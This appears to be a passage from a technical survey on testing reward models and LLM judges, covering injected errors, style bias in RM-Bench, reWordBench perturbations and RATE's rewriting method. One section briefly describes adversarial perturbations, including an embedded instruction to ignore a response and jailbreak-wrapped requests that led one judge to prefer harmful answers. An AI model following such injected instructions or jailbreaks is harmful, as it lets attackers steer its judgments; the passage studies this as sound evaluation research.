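Comparing the answers side by side avoids the shared top score, but the judge can still declare a tie or change its verdict when the order changes. These are GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on the 1,884 errors, with the prompt used in the table:

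| Verdict over both orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Original answer both times | 979 |
| Tie | 410 |
| Verdict changed with the order | 427 |
| Edited answer both times | 67 |
| No recorded result | 1 |

GPT-4 Turbo consistently preferred the damaged answer in only 67 pairs. In 62 of these, the error was a wrong assumption added to the answer, a type with only 81 pairs in total. Either GPT-4 Turbo favored the added material, or many of these edits didn't make the answer worse, even though the students had approved them.

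A judge that detects 52% of errors under FBI's rules is much better than a reward model with 52% pairwise accuracy. A reward model's scores almost never tie exactly, so one that couldn't detect an error would still pass about half the tests by chance. If each tie and each changed verdict counted as half a pass instead of a failure, GPT-4 Turbo's pass rate would rise from 52% to 74%.

Reward models also score each response alone. Their finer scale avoids ties between high-scoring responses, but the margin between two responses can be as small as the 0.01 in the Schrödinger's cat example. RM-Bench tests reward models with injected factual errors and also varies the style of the responses.

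### Mathematical judges in 2026

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested more recent judges on mathematical solutions. CoT-Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve in $k$ attempts. An attempt counts only if the final answer is correct and an LLM judge approves the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). The measure therefore depends on the judge noticing bad reasoning.

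The researchers selected 720 correctly answered solutions by two Qwen3.5 models to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They kept an unedited version of each as a control and made four damaged copies:

- One number in the middle of the reasoning is wrong, and the final answer is still correct.
- The last quarter of the reasoning is missing, and the correct final answer follows the gap.
- Only the final answer is wrong.
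- The same wrong value replaces the correct answer everywhere, so the reasoning appears to support it.

A program made every edit by a fixed rule. The wrong numbers were all near misses, such as a value one or two away, or one with two digits swapped. Each judge gave every version three yes-or-no verdicts, and a version passed if it got more approvals than rejections. The table gives the share that did not pass:

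| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.1% | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| One number wrong in the reasoning | 6.9% | 1.8% | 8.1% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning missing | 14.9% | 7.9% | 13.3% |
| Only the final answer wrong | 81.9% | 65.7% | 29.4% |
| Wrong answer used throughout | 75.4% | 45.8% | 38.2% |

The first row gives the false alarm rate. None of the judges rejected solutions with a wrong number in the reasoning more often than unedited ones, so they showed no sign of detecting this error. Removing reasoning raised the rejection rate by only 3 to 8 points, even though the cut was visible.

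V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions in which only the final answer was wrong. A judge can catch this error by comparing the answer with the end of the reasoning, without checking any mathematics. That comparison no longer helped when the wrong value ran through the whole solution. Both judges then rejected fewer solutions, even though more of the text was wrong. R1-distill, the small judge that CoT-Pass@k specifies, showed the opposite pattern and accepted most wrong answers of both kinds.

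Taşaltı and colleagues prompted the judge to identify calculation errors even if the final answer was correct, and to decide whether the solution was free of errors in reasoning. By that standard, the judges should have rejected more of the altered solutions than of the originals, even if some of the wrong numbers were only slips and the later steps still used the right ones. The researchers did not check by hand whether each altered number affected the steps after it.

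GPT-4 Turbo missed only 23% of FBI's calculation errors when scoring answers alone, but this does not mean that judges have got worse. The competition solutions in the 2026 study had median lengths of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the wrong number was a tiny part of each one. Length is probably not the full explanation, since the judges also missed these errors in the Portuguese exam solutions, whose median length was 3,700 tokens.

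The three judges are open-weight models, and none is a leading laboratory's strongest model. However, Taşaltı and colleagues cite concurrent work by Sun and others in which frontier judges rated as flawless up to half of a set of solutions that had correct answers but invalid reasoning. Weak checking of reasoning is therefore not limited to small judges.

The weakness also limits what CoT-Pass@k can measure. With 64 attempts per problem, requiring the judge's approval lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for an earlier generation of models, but by only 4.1 points for the current generation. A judge that mostly checks whether the reasoning agrees with the answer will reject few correct answers when nearly all of them pass that check.

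### Minor and major errors

A tester can make two damaged copies of a response, one slightly wrong and one badly wrong, and require the scores to fall in that order:

$$R(x, y) > R(x, y_{\text{minor}}) > R(x, y_{\text{major}})$$

*DHP Benchmark* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses graded edits of this kind to test LLM judges. One edit deletes random characters from news summaries that average 340 characters, with 10 deleted in the minor version and 50 in the major version. Another edit shuffles either two sentences or all of them.

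The judges scored each text on its own. For each type of edit, Wang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the scores of 100 originals with those of their damaged copies. They converted the p-value into a discernment score, $D = \log_{0.05}(p)$, which is 1 at the usual threshold of 0.05 and 2 at 0.0025. Most judges averaged above 1, and the researchers recommended GPT-4 Turbo as the most reliable.

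The two studies measure different things, which is why this seems to contradict FBI's results. Suppose a judge lowers its score for 5 of the 100 damaged texts and leaves the other 95 unchanged. The test excludes the unchanged pairs, and the chance that all five changes go the right way by luck is 1 in 32, or about 0.031. That gives a discernment score of 1.16, so the judge passes despite missing 95% of the errors. The test can show that a judge reacts to a type of error, but it gives little information about how often.

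FBI offers some evidence that judges can also grade the severity of errors. With the original answer as a reference, GPT-4 Turbo sensibly took off more points for calculation errors than for spelling errors, generally speaking. It gave a score of 9 out of 10 to 72 of the 100 answers with spelling errors, and a score below 8 to 131 of the 149 answers with calculation errors.

The size of a numerical change is a poor measure of severity, though, because on a competition problem with one exact answer, any other answer is wrong, however close. In the 2026 study, when a wrong answer ran through the whole solution, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of wrong answers within 1% of the correct value and 26% of those more than double it, perhaps because the larger changes made the answer implausible.

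### Editing by rule or by language model

Rules give the tester more control. Anyone can reproduce the edit exactly, and it doesn't depend on a language model following instructions. But rules apply regardless of what the text means. If the answer to a problem is 12, replacing every 12 in the solution could also change an unrelated 12 in an earlier step. A rule for dropping nouns from image captions turned "A small boy playing with a red ball" into "A small playing with a red", a mistake that few current language models would make.

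A language model can write more natural errors than rules can, including ones that are hard to specify as a rule, such as a wrong assumption or a confused order of events. But its edits need to be checked, as the failed ones in FBI show. Some methods combine rules and language models. For example, Sai and colleagues used rules to choose and mask certain words, then had the language model RoBERTa fill the gaps.

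Both methods can leave traces that reveal which response was damaged. Cutting off the end of a solution leaves a visible gap, and a judge may react to the gap without detecting that an argument is missing. A language model may leave its own phrasing in the passage it edits, especially if a person or a different model wrote the original. FBI reduces this risk by using GPT-4 Turbo to write both the original and the damaged version.

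The best check for traces left by editing is to make harmless edits by the same method as the damaging ones. A program that replaces a number with a wrong one can also replace "12" with "twelve" in another copy, and a language model that rewrites a sentence to add an error can also rewrite it without one. If a reward model lowers its score equally for the harmless and damaging edits, it is reacting to the editing, and scoring the original above the damaged copy is not evidence that it recognised the error.

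## Varying style while correctness stays fixed

An injected error usually leaves a response's length and layout unchanged, but in practice a reward model often has to compare a short correct answer with a long, neatly formatted wrong one. RM-Bench covers this case by varying style (length and formatting) independently of correctness. Each item has one correct and one incorrect response, both written in the same three styles, and the benchmark compares every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one.

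### Where the pairs come from

Liu and colleagues list 1,327 items in four domains. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote most of the responses, but the rejected ones came about in quite different ways:

| Domain | Items | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer to a factual question | The same answer with an injected factual error |
| Code | 228 | A GPT-4o program that passes the unit tests | Another GPT-4o program that fails them |
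| Math | 529 | A GPT-4o solution with the right final answer | Another GPT-4o solution with a wrong final answer |
| Safety, should answer | 157 | GPT-4o's answer to a harmless question that sounds alarming | A refusal by GPT-4o, under instructions to be over-cautious |
| Safety, should refuse | 284 | GPT-4o's refusal of a harmful request | A harmful answer from an uncensored model based on Llama 3.1 8B |

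Only the chat pairs, about a tenth of the benchmark, are true edits. For these, Liu and colleagues took prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended questions, and removed 286 that didn't depend on factual knowledge, leaving 519. They then gave GPT-4o 23 worked examples of how to corrupt a correct text. One example adds a third, "middle" cruciate ligament to a description of the human knee. People checked that the original answer was correct and that the edited one contained the error, and dropped the prompt if either check failed.

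The October 2024 version of the paper gives the number of chat items left after this check as 183 in the text and 129 in the table of statistics. Its chat scores almost certainly come from 183 items. One reward model has a chat score of 33.88% on three comparisons per item. With 183 items, that is 186 out of 549 comparisons. With 129 items there would be 387 comparisons, and no whole number out of 387 gives 33.88%.

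For the code and math pairs, GPT-4o solved each problem several times, and a program picked one correct and one incorrect solution. One code task is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so "14.5" should give 15. The rejected program uses Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds halves to the nearest even number and gives 14. The chosen program has extra code to handle halves. The label is reliable because it comes from unit tests, but the programs differ in length as well as correctness.

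In the safety domain, one response refuses and the other complies, so their content differs greatly. In the "should refuse" items, the two responses also come from different models, the weakness Liu and colleagues criticised in RewardBench.

### Three styles and nine comparisons

GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. Liu and colleagues used this as the starting point for the three styles:

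1. They kept the original response as the detailed Markdown version.
2. GPT-4o removed the Markdown, with instructions not to alter the content. This gave the detailed plain version.
3. GPT-4o summarised the plain version. This gave the concise version.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, a study of how to reduce style bias, describe the three styles as having increasing style rank. We can number the ranks 0 for concise, 1 for detailed and 2 for detailed with Markdown. Pairing each chosen version with each rejected version gives nine comparisons per item. The table shows the difficulty level of each, with the chosen response's rank minus the rejected response's rank in brackets:

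| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal (0) | Hard (−1) | Hard (−2) |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy (+1) | Normal (0) | Hard (−1) |
| **Chosen: Markdown** | Easy (+2) | Easy (+1) | Normal (0) |

Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of items in which the chosen response with style rank $i$ scores higher than the rejected response with style rank $j$. The three accuracies are then

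$$\text{Easy} = \frac{A_{10}+A_{20}+A_{21}}{3}, \qquad \text{Normal} = \frac{A_{00}+A_{11}+A_{22}}{3}, \qquad \text{Hard} = \frac{A_{01}+A_{02}+A_{12}}{3}$$

Easy accuracy measures performance when style favours the chosen response, Normal accuracy when it favours neither, and Hard accuracy when it favours the rejected one. A reward model that judged only content would get the same score at all three levels. One that judged only style rank would get 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Its average would be about 50%, the same as random guessing, so the average alone can't distinguish a strong style bias from no preference.

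### How well the styles are controlled

The average lengths of the responses, in tokens, show how much the styles differ in each domain. Each cell gives the chosen response first and the rejected response second:

| Domain | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Safety | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |
| Math | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
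| Code | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

In chat, the detailed version of a correct answer is almost nine times as long as the concise one. In code it is only a quarter longer, presumably because a program can't be shortened much and still run. A Hard comparison is therefore a much stronger test of length bias in chat than in code, so the two domains' scores are not directly comparable.

Chosen and rejected responses match very closely in math and code but less closely in chat, where the detailed rejected responses are about 16% longer than the chosen ones. Two of the three Normal comparisons in chat are therefore slightly biased toward the rejected response if a reward model scores longer responses higher.

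Removing the Markdown also seems to have removed content. In the safety domain, it cut the average chosen response from 385 tokens to 172, far more than the markup alone could account for. In the item about Schrödinger's cat, the Markdown version of the correct answer mentions a Geiger counter, poison and a hammer, all missing from the plain version. A reward model may therefore prefer a Markdown response partly for its extra information. Preferring a wrong answer to a correct one is still an error, but the second step in style changes more than formatting. Summarising may also leave out the error that makes the rejected response wrong.

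### Results in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The one with the highest average accuracy, 70.1%, was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Math | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Safety, should refuse | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% |
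| Overall | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |

The paper's abstract describes 46.6% as the average performance of state-of-the-art models. In fact, it is this one model's Hard accuracy.

The overall figures weight the four domains equally, and the safety domain raises them a lot. Across chat, math and code, the average Hard accuracy was only 31%, meaning that this reward model scored the wrong answer higher about two times out of three when that answer was longer or better formatted. Its 80% Normal accuracy in chat shows that it had some ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but the difference in style usually affected the score more.

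These results are now history, but the variation between models is still instructive:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 52.2% |

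The first three models have nearly the same average, but their Hard accuracy differs by almost ten points. SOLAR did better on Hard than on Easy, so it leaned towards plainer responses. Its Hard accuracy of 69.4% was one of the highest in the study, although its Normal accuracy was below Skywork's. The Tulu model was close to chance when the styles matched and nearly always chose the more elaborate response when they didn't.

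Style can also affect the same reward model more in one domain than in another. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 75.5%, 71.6% and 67.0% on Easy, Normal and Hard math, but 92.7%, 72.3% and 20.0% on the same levels in chat. The larger difference in length between chat responses probably explains some of the steeper drop in chat, but InternLM2 also scored only 22.8% on Hard code, where the lengths differ least.

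Liu and colleagues also compared ordinary reward models with models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same preference data. DPO trains a policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained policy can also act as a reward model. Its score for a response is the log probability it assigns to that response minus the log probability the model assigned before training. The DPO models had a higher average accuracy on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points.

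The effect on style bias was less consistent. With HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, Hard accuracy was 49.7% for the ordinary reward model and 69.6% for the DPO model. With Nectar, another preference dataset, it was 45.4% for the ordinary model and 25.4% for the DPO model. So neither the data nor the training method alone determined the bias.

A reward model can also score correctness separately from other qualities. Nemotron-340B-Reward, for example, gives one score for correctness and another for verbosity. Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for the concise and detailed responses. The correctness scores clearly separated chosen from rejected responses only in the safety domain. In math and code, the scores of chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily, so the correctness score was not a reliable measure of correctness there.

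### A simple model of content and style

A small calculation can help separate the effect of content from the effect of style in the three accuracies. It is only an illustration, and it does not appear in Liu and colleagues' paper. Suppose that the margin between the chosen and the rejected response is

$$\text{margin} = a + k\,d + \varepsilon$$

where $a$ is the average advantage that the reward model gives to the correct response, $d$ is the difference in style rank, $k$ is the effect of one step in style, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation between items. If $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a positive margin is

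$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(a + k\,d)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

We can estimate $a$ and $k$ from Skywork's overall scores:

1. In the Normal comparisons $d$ is 0, so $\Phi(a) = 0.747$ and $a$ is about 0.67.
2. Two of the three Hard comparisons have $d = -1$ and the other has $d = -2$. Their average accuracy is 46.6% if $k$ is about 0.57. The model then implies 54% accuracy for a difference of one step and 32% for a difference of two.
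3. The Easy comparisons have $d = 1$ twice and $d = 2$ once. With the same $a$ and $k$, the predicted Easy accuracy is about 91.5%. The observed figure was 89.0%.

The same calculation for the separate domains gives:

| Skywork's scores | $a$ | $k$ | Predicted Easy | Observed Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.67 | 0.57 | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Chat | 0.84 | 0.98 | 97.6% | 94.7% |
| Math | 0.41 | 0.77 | 91.2% | 87.6% |
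| Code | 0.17 | 0.52 | 80.0% | 75.9% |

In chat, math and code, $k$ is larger than $a$, so a single step in style outweighs the average advantage of being correct. The reward model identified correct answers best in chat, but style also had its largest effect there. In code, style had a smaller effect, but the reward model was so poor at identifying working programs that style still decided most comparisons.

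The illustration assumes that the step from concise to detailed equals the step from plain text to Markdown, and that style helps the chosen response exactly as much as it hurts it. It also assumes that an error is equally noticeable in all three styles, and that $a$ and $k$ are the same for every item. The last assumption is certainly false for the overall scores, which combine safety items with much harder code items. Variation between items may also explain why the predicted Easy accuracy is always too high, because the formula overstates the gain on Easy if style affects some items strongly and others barely. The values of $a$ and $k$ are therefore rough summaries, not measurements of anything inside the reward model.

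### Newer reward models

Newer reward models have surpassed the 2024 scores on this test. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a series of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Wang and colleagues describe these models as state of the art on RM-Bench for robustness to length and formatting. None is larger than the 2024 Skywork model, so a small reward model need not have as strong a style bias as that one.

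But many newer reward models still show the 2024 pattern. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the first three models in the next table, two of which came out with RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. The fourth is the model Wang and colleagues started from. The last result comes from *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), which proposes a different way to turn a model's internal activations into a score.

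| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7% | 75.8% | 43.8% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 85.5% | 73.3% | 51.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Skywork's 2024 data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with AdaJudge | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 71.1% |

Good, fairly recent training data and a newer base model were not enough to remove the problem in these reward models. Most of them were baselines for experiments on reducing bias, so they don't show the best that was possible in 2026.

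A reward model's average accuracy can rise even as its style bias gets stronger. When Miao and colleagues applied their method to a reward model based on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, its average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 59.8%. Normal accuracy, measured on pairs with matching styles, rose from 60.2% to 66.0%, and Easy accuracy rose from 79.1% to 92.2%. But Hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%, because the new version was more easily misled by style when the styles differed.

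The reverse can happen too, as Sun and colleagues found when they tried to remove formatting bias without retraining. They had a language model write 500 responses in Markdown and then strip out the markup while keeping the wording, which controls style more tightly than RM-Bench does. They used these pairs to compare two methods:

- The simpler method takes the average difference between the reward model's internal activations for the Markdown and plain versions, and subtracts it whenever the model scores a response. For the 2024 Skywork model, this raised Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%. It also cut Normal accuracy from 74.9% to 54.0% and Easy accuracy from 88.9% to 20.8%.
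- SteerRM uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of separate features, and switches off the ten most closely associated with Markdown. This raised Skywork's Hard accuracy to 56.5%, with Normal at 74.1% and Easy at 83.9%.

The model scored 81.5% on Hard because it had acquired a strong preference for plainer text, and it could barely recognise correct answers any more. SteerRM's smaller gain is the better result because the reward model kept nearly all of its Normal accuracy. Across six reward models, SteerRM on average raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1 and Normal accuracy by 1.0.

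(Skywork's Hard accuracy before any change is slightly higher here than the 46.6% in the 2024 paper. Part of the reason is probably that the benchmark's scoring code weights the two safety sets by their number of items, whereas the 2024 averages match equal weights.)

Wang and colleagues instead estimated how much each training pair affected the Gemma reward model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, reweighted the pairs accordingly, and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points to 56.6%, while Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points and Normal accuracy by 1.5. In terms of the illustration above, $k$ fell from about 0.56 to 0.25 and $a$ from about 0.54 to 0.50. The reward model became much less sensitive to style but no better at recognising correct answers.

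However, they used RM-Bench itself to choose the weights, so the gain on Hard is not an independent test of the method. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which they kept for validation, fell by 1.4 points.

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, but other aspects of style can matter too. Sun and colleagues added small markers of politeness to the rejected responses in a separate test set, and the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. Liu and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly preferred programs without explanation, a preference that RM-Bench's three styles don't test.

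### Changes that should preserve the order

RM-Bench gives the chosen and rejected responses different styles. A tester can also change the form of a whole test item and check whether the reward model still prefers the same response. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 such changes to the pairs in RewardBench. If $\tilde{x}$, $\tilde{y}_c$ and $\tilde{y}_r$ are the changed prompt and responses, they require

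$$\mathbb{1}\big[R(x,y_c) > R(x,y_r)\big] = \mathbb{1}\big[R(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_c) > R(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_r)\big]$$

This is an invariance test of the verdict, so the scores themselves may change. Putting quotation marks around a response arguably makes it slightly worse, so a lower score would be reasonable. But if both responses get the quotation marks, the better one should still score higher. Since the tester already knows which response is better, the changed pair is also a directional expectation test by itself.

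Wu and colleagues divide the changes into three families. The nine controlled changes follow fixed templates. The ten naturalistic changes imitate noise that a reward model might meet in use, such as typing errors, paraphrases and mistakes in transcribed speech. The nine targeted changes apply only to code, math or safety. These are some of the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a revised version of the reward model discussed above:

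| Family | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and responses | 91% | 92% |
| | Chosen response placed above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% | 82% |
| | Every letter of the prompt shifted 13 places in the alphabet | 91% | 66% |
| Naturalistic | One word deleted from the prompt and from each response | 91% | 89% |
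| | Two neighbouring letters swapped in half of the words | 91% | 84% |
| | Prompt and responses paraphrased by a language model | 91% | 75% |
| | Letters replaced by characters that look the same | 90% | 59% |
| Targeted | "# bad" added to every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| | "# bad" added to the correct program and "# good" to the wrong one | 93% | 22% |
| | Each program followed by the other one, which never runs | 93% | 15% |
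| | Answer formats swapped in math | 95% | 73% |

The average drop in each family, calculated from the paper's results with equal weight for each change, varied considerably between models. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative number means that accuracy rose:

| Model | Controlled | Naturalistic | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
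| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, an LLM judge | 6 | 8 | 13 |

QRM seems the most robust, but its accuracy on the full set was only 71% before any changes, and some changes raised it. When Wu and colleagues appended meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompt and responses, its accuracy rose to 83%. A small average drop can therefore result from large gains and losses that offset each other. Size did not guarantee robustness, as the 27-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy than the 8-billion-parameter one on naturalistic changes.

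The averages also mix changes of very different severity. For safety items, Wu and colleagues wrapped the request in one of four jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a language model to ignore its safety rules. The accuracy of Skywork's 8B model stayed between 87% and 95%. But the accuracy of Self-taught-evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter LLM judge, fell from 91% to 8% on one jailbreak. It almost always preferred the harmful answer to the refusal, possibly because it treated the jailbreak as an instruction that a good response should follow.

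Some of these changes are fairer tests than others. Adding "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to the wrong one doesn't change what either program does, but it gives the correct program misleading comments. A reviewer might reasonably lower its score a little for that, though not enough to prefer a program that doesn't work. Adding "# bad" to both programs is fairer, and it did not change accuracy. The naturalistic changes can also alter meaning. In Wu and colleagues' example of transcribed speech, "Dolphin and shark" became "Dolphin in Shark".

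### Swapping the answer formats

Swapping the answer formats in math is the closest to RM-Bench's approach, because it reverses a stylistic difference between the two responses. In RewardBench's math pairs, LaTeX boxes and "# Answer" headings distinguish the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Wu and colleagues swapped these formats and left the rest of the solutions unchanged. The accuracy of Skywork's 8B model fell from just over 95% to 73%.

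This is clear evidence that the reward model had learned to use the format. But the format was not its main source of information, because a reward model that relied on it completely would have fallen from 95% to about 5%. We can use the normal curve again for a rough estimate of its accuracy with no difference in format. If the box adds $f$ to the margin when the chosen response has it and subtracts $f$ when the rejected response has it, then

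$$\Phi(a + f) = 0.95, \qquad \Phi(a - f) = 0.73$$

This gives $a \approx 1.13$ and $f \approx 0.52$, so accuracy without the format cue would be $\Phi(1.13)$, or about 87%. By this estimate, the artifact added about 8 points to the reward model's score on RewardBench's math pairs.

This was also the largest drop among the ten models tested. Skywork's 27B reward model lost 19 points, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B lost 8, and InternLM2-20B-Reward gained about one. The same flaw in a benchmark can therefore raise one model's score by a lot and leave another's unchanged, which makes their ranking unreliable. Of the seven reward models, the most accurate on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

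The large drop after paraphrasing may have a similar cause. Skywork's 8B model lost 16 points when a language model paraphrased the prompt and both responses, but only 3 to 6 points for various kinds of typing errors, even though these make the text look much worse. Typing errors leave most of each writer's phrasing intact, whereas paraphrasing replaces it with a single model's phrasing. If a reward model had partly relied on the stronger writer's style to rank RewardBench's pairs, paraphrasing would remove that clue. Alternatively, the paraphrases may have corrected some errors in the rejected responses or introduced new ones into the chosen responses. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so they can't rule this out.

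## Measuring the effect of one attribute by rewriting

A language model that paraphrases a response may change more than the wording. Similarly, rewriting a response to measure how a reward model reacts to one attribute, such as length, jargon or a positive tone, may change other attributes too.

A directional expectation test shows whether the right response scored higher, but not how much an attribute changes the score. Suppose adding jargon raises the reward of 90 responses by 0.1 and lowers the reward of another 10 by 2. The versions with jargon win 90% of the comparisons, yet jargon lowers the reward by 0.11 on average.

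### Why existing responses are a poor guide

The simplest way to estimate an attribute's effect on reward is to take the average reward of responses that have the attribute and subtract the average reward of those that lack it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive method. It fails when the attribute is correlated with something else that affects the reward.

For example, suppose a reward model takes 2 points off any film review with typing errors and ignores whether the review is positive. In a set of 200 reviews, the negative ones happen to be sloppier:

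| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No typing errors (reward 0) | 90 | 40 |
| Typing errors (reward −2) | 10 | 60 |
| Average reward | −0.2 | −1.2 |

The naive method estimates that a positive tone adds 1 point, but the real effect is zero. Collecting more reviews from the same source would not correct the estimate.

The quantity that the tester wants is the average treatment effect (ATE), a term from the statistics of medical trials. Let $Y(1)$ be a response with the attribute and $Y(0)$ the same response without it, identical in every other way. Then

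$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

where $X$ is the prompt. Reber and colleagues also define the effect separately for responses that already have the attribute and for those that lack it. These can differ a lot. Lengthening a terse answer may supply a missing explanation, while shortening a long one may remove only repetition.

### Rewriting twice

A dataset contains only one version of each response, so the tester has to create the other. A language model can write it, but it also makes changes that nobody requested. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typing errors, whatever the instruction. RATE deals with this by rewriting each response twice. For a response that has the attribute, the steps are:

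1. GPT-4o rewrites the response to remove the attribute, with instructions to change nothing else.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the result to put the attribute back.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the tester subtracts the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.

For a response that lacks the attribute, GPT-4o adds it first and then removes it. The score of the original response is not used in either case. Let $y_i^{+}$ be the rewrite of response $i$ that has the attribute and $y_i^{-}$ the rewrite that lacks it. The estimate is the average difference in reward between them over $n$ responses:

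$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[R(x_i, y_i^{+}) - R(x_i, y_i^{-})\big]$$

Reber and colleagues illustrate the correction with an attribute that should not matter at all, whether a film review starts with a vowel. One review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The first rewrite drops the opening "It" and corrects the spelling, and the second restores "It":

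| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because both are spelled correctly.

The correction assumes that the unrequested changes follow the same distribution whether GPT-4o adds or removes the attribute, and that their effect on the reward is simply added to the combined effect of the attribute and everything the rewriting leaves unchanged. If both assumptions hold, the expected effect of the unrequested changes is the same for the two rewrites and cancels in the subtraction. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is then correct on average and approaches the true effect as the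 number of responses grows. They present the proof as evidence that the method can work, and don't claim that real rewrites meet these assumptions.

They therefore tested RATE where they knew roughly what the answer should be:

- They added typing errors to a growing share of the words in reviews that start with a vowel. The naive estimate and the estimate from a single rewrite became more and more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero.
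- They used a sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be close to zero. In the most extreme dataset, every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate followed this correlation closely, and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero. RATE's estimate did not drift.
- They measured the effect of helpfulness on the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM, and increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in the data. RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant, as it should. This test shows stability only, since nobody knew the size of the true effect.

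### Biases that shrank

On several leading reward models of 2024, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The methods also differed in how they compared FsfairX with a later reward model, which the company NCSOFT trained to correct several of FsfairX's apparent biases, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the later model may have started to penalise complexity.

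Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. The individual scores they print give an idea of why. For eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations for lay readers, averaging ArmoRM's scores gives these effects of being longer:

| Method | Estimated effect of length |
|---|---|
| Naive | +0.014 |
| One rewrite | +0.019 |
| Two rewrites (RATE) | +0.002 |

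Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show what the second rewrite does. One short answer, written without capital letters, scored 0.117. The longer rewrite scored 0.155, and shortening it again lowered the score only to 0.147, so most of the gain apparently came from tidier prose rather than length.

This doesn't contradict RM-Bench's finding that reward models strongly prefer longer responses, because the longer responses there also contained more information. GPT-4o may be unable to restore the details it removed when it lengthens an answer it has shortened, so RATE comes closer to measuring the effect of length without additional content. Both results are consistent with a reward model that rewards the content longer answers usually have.

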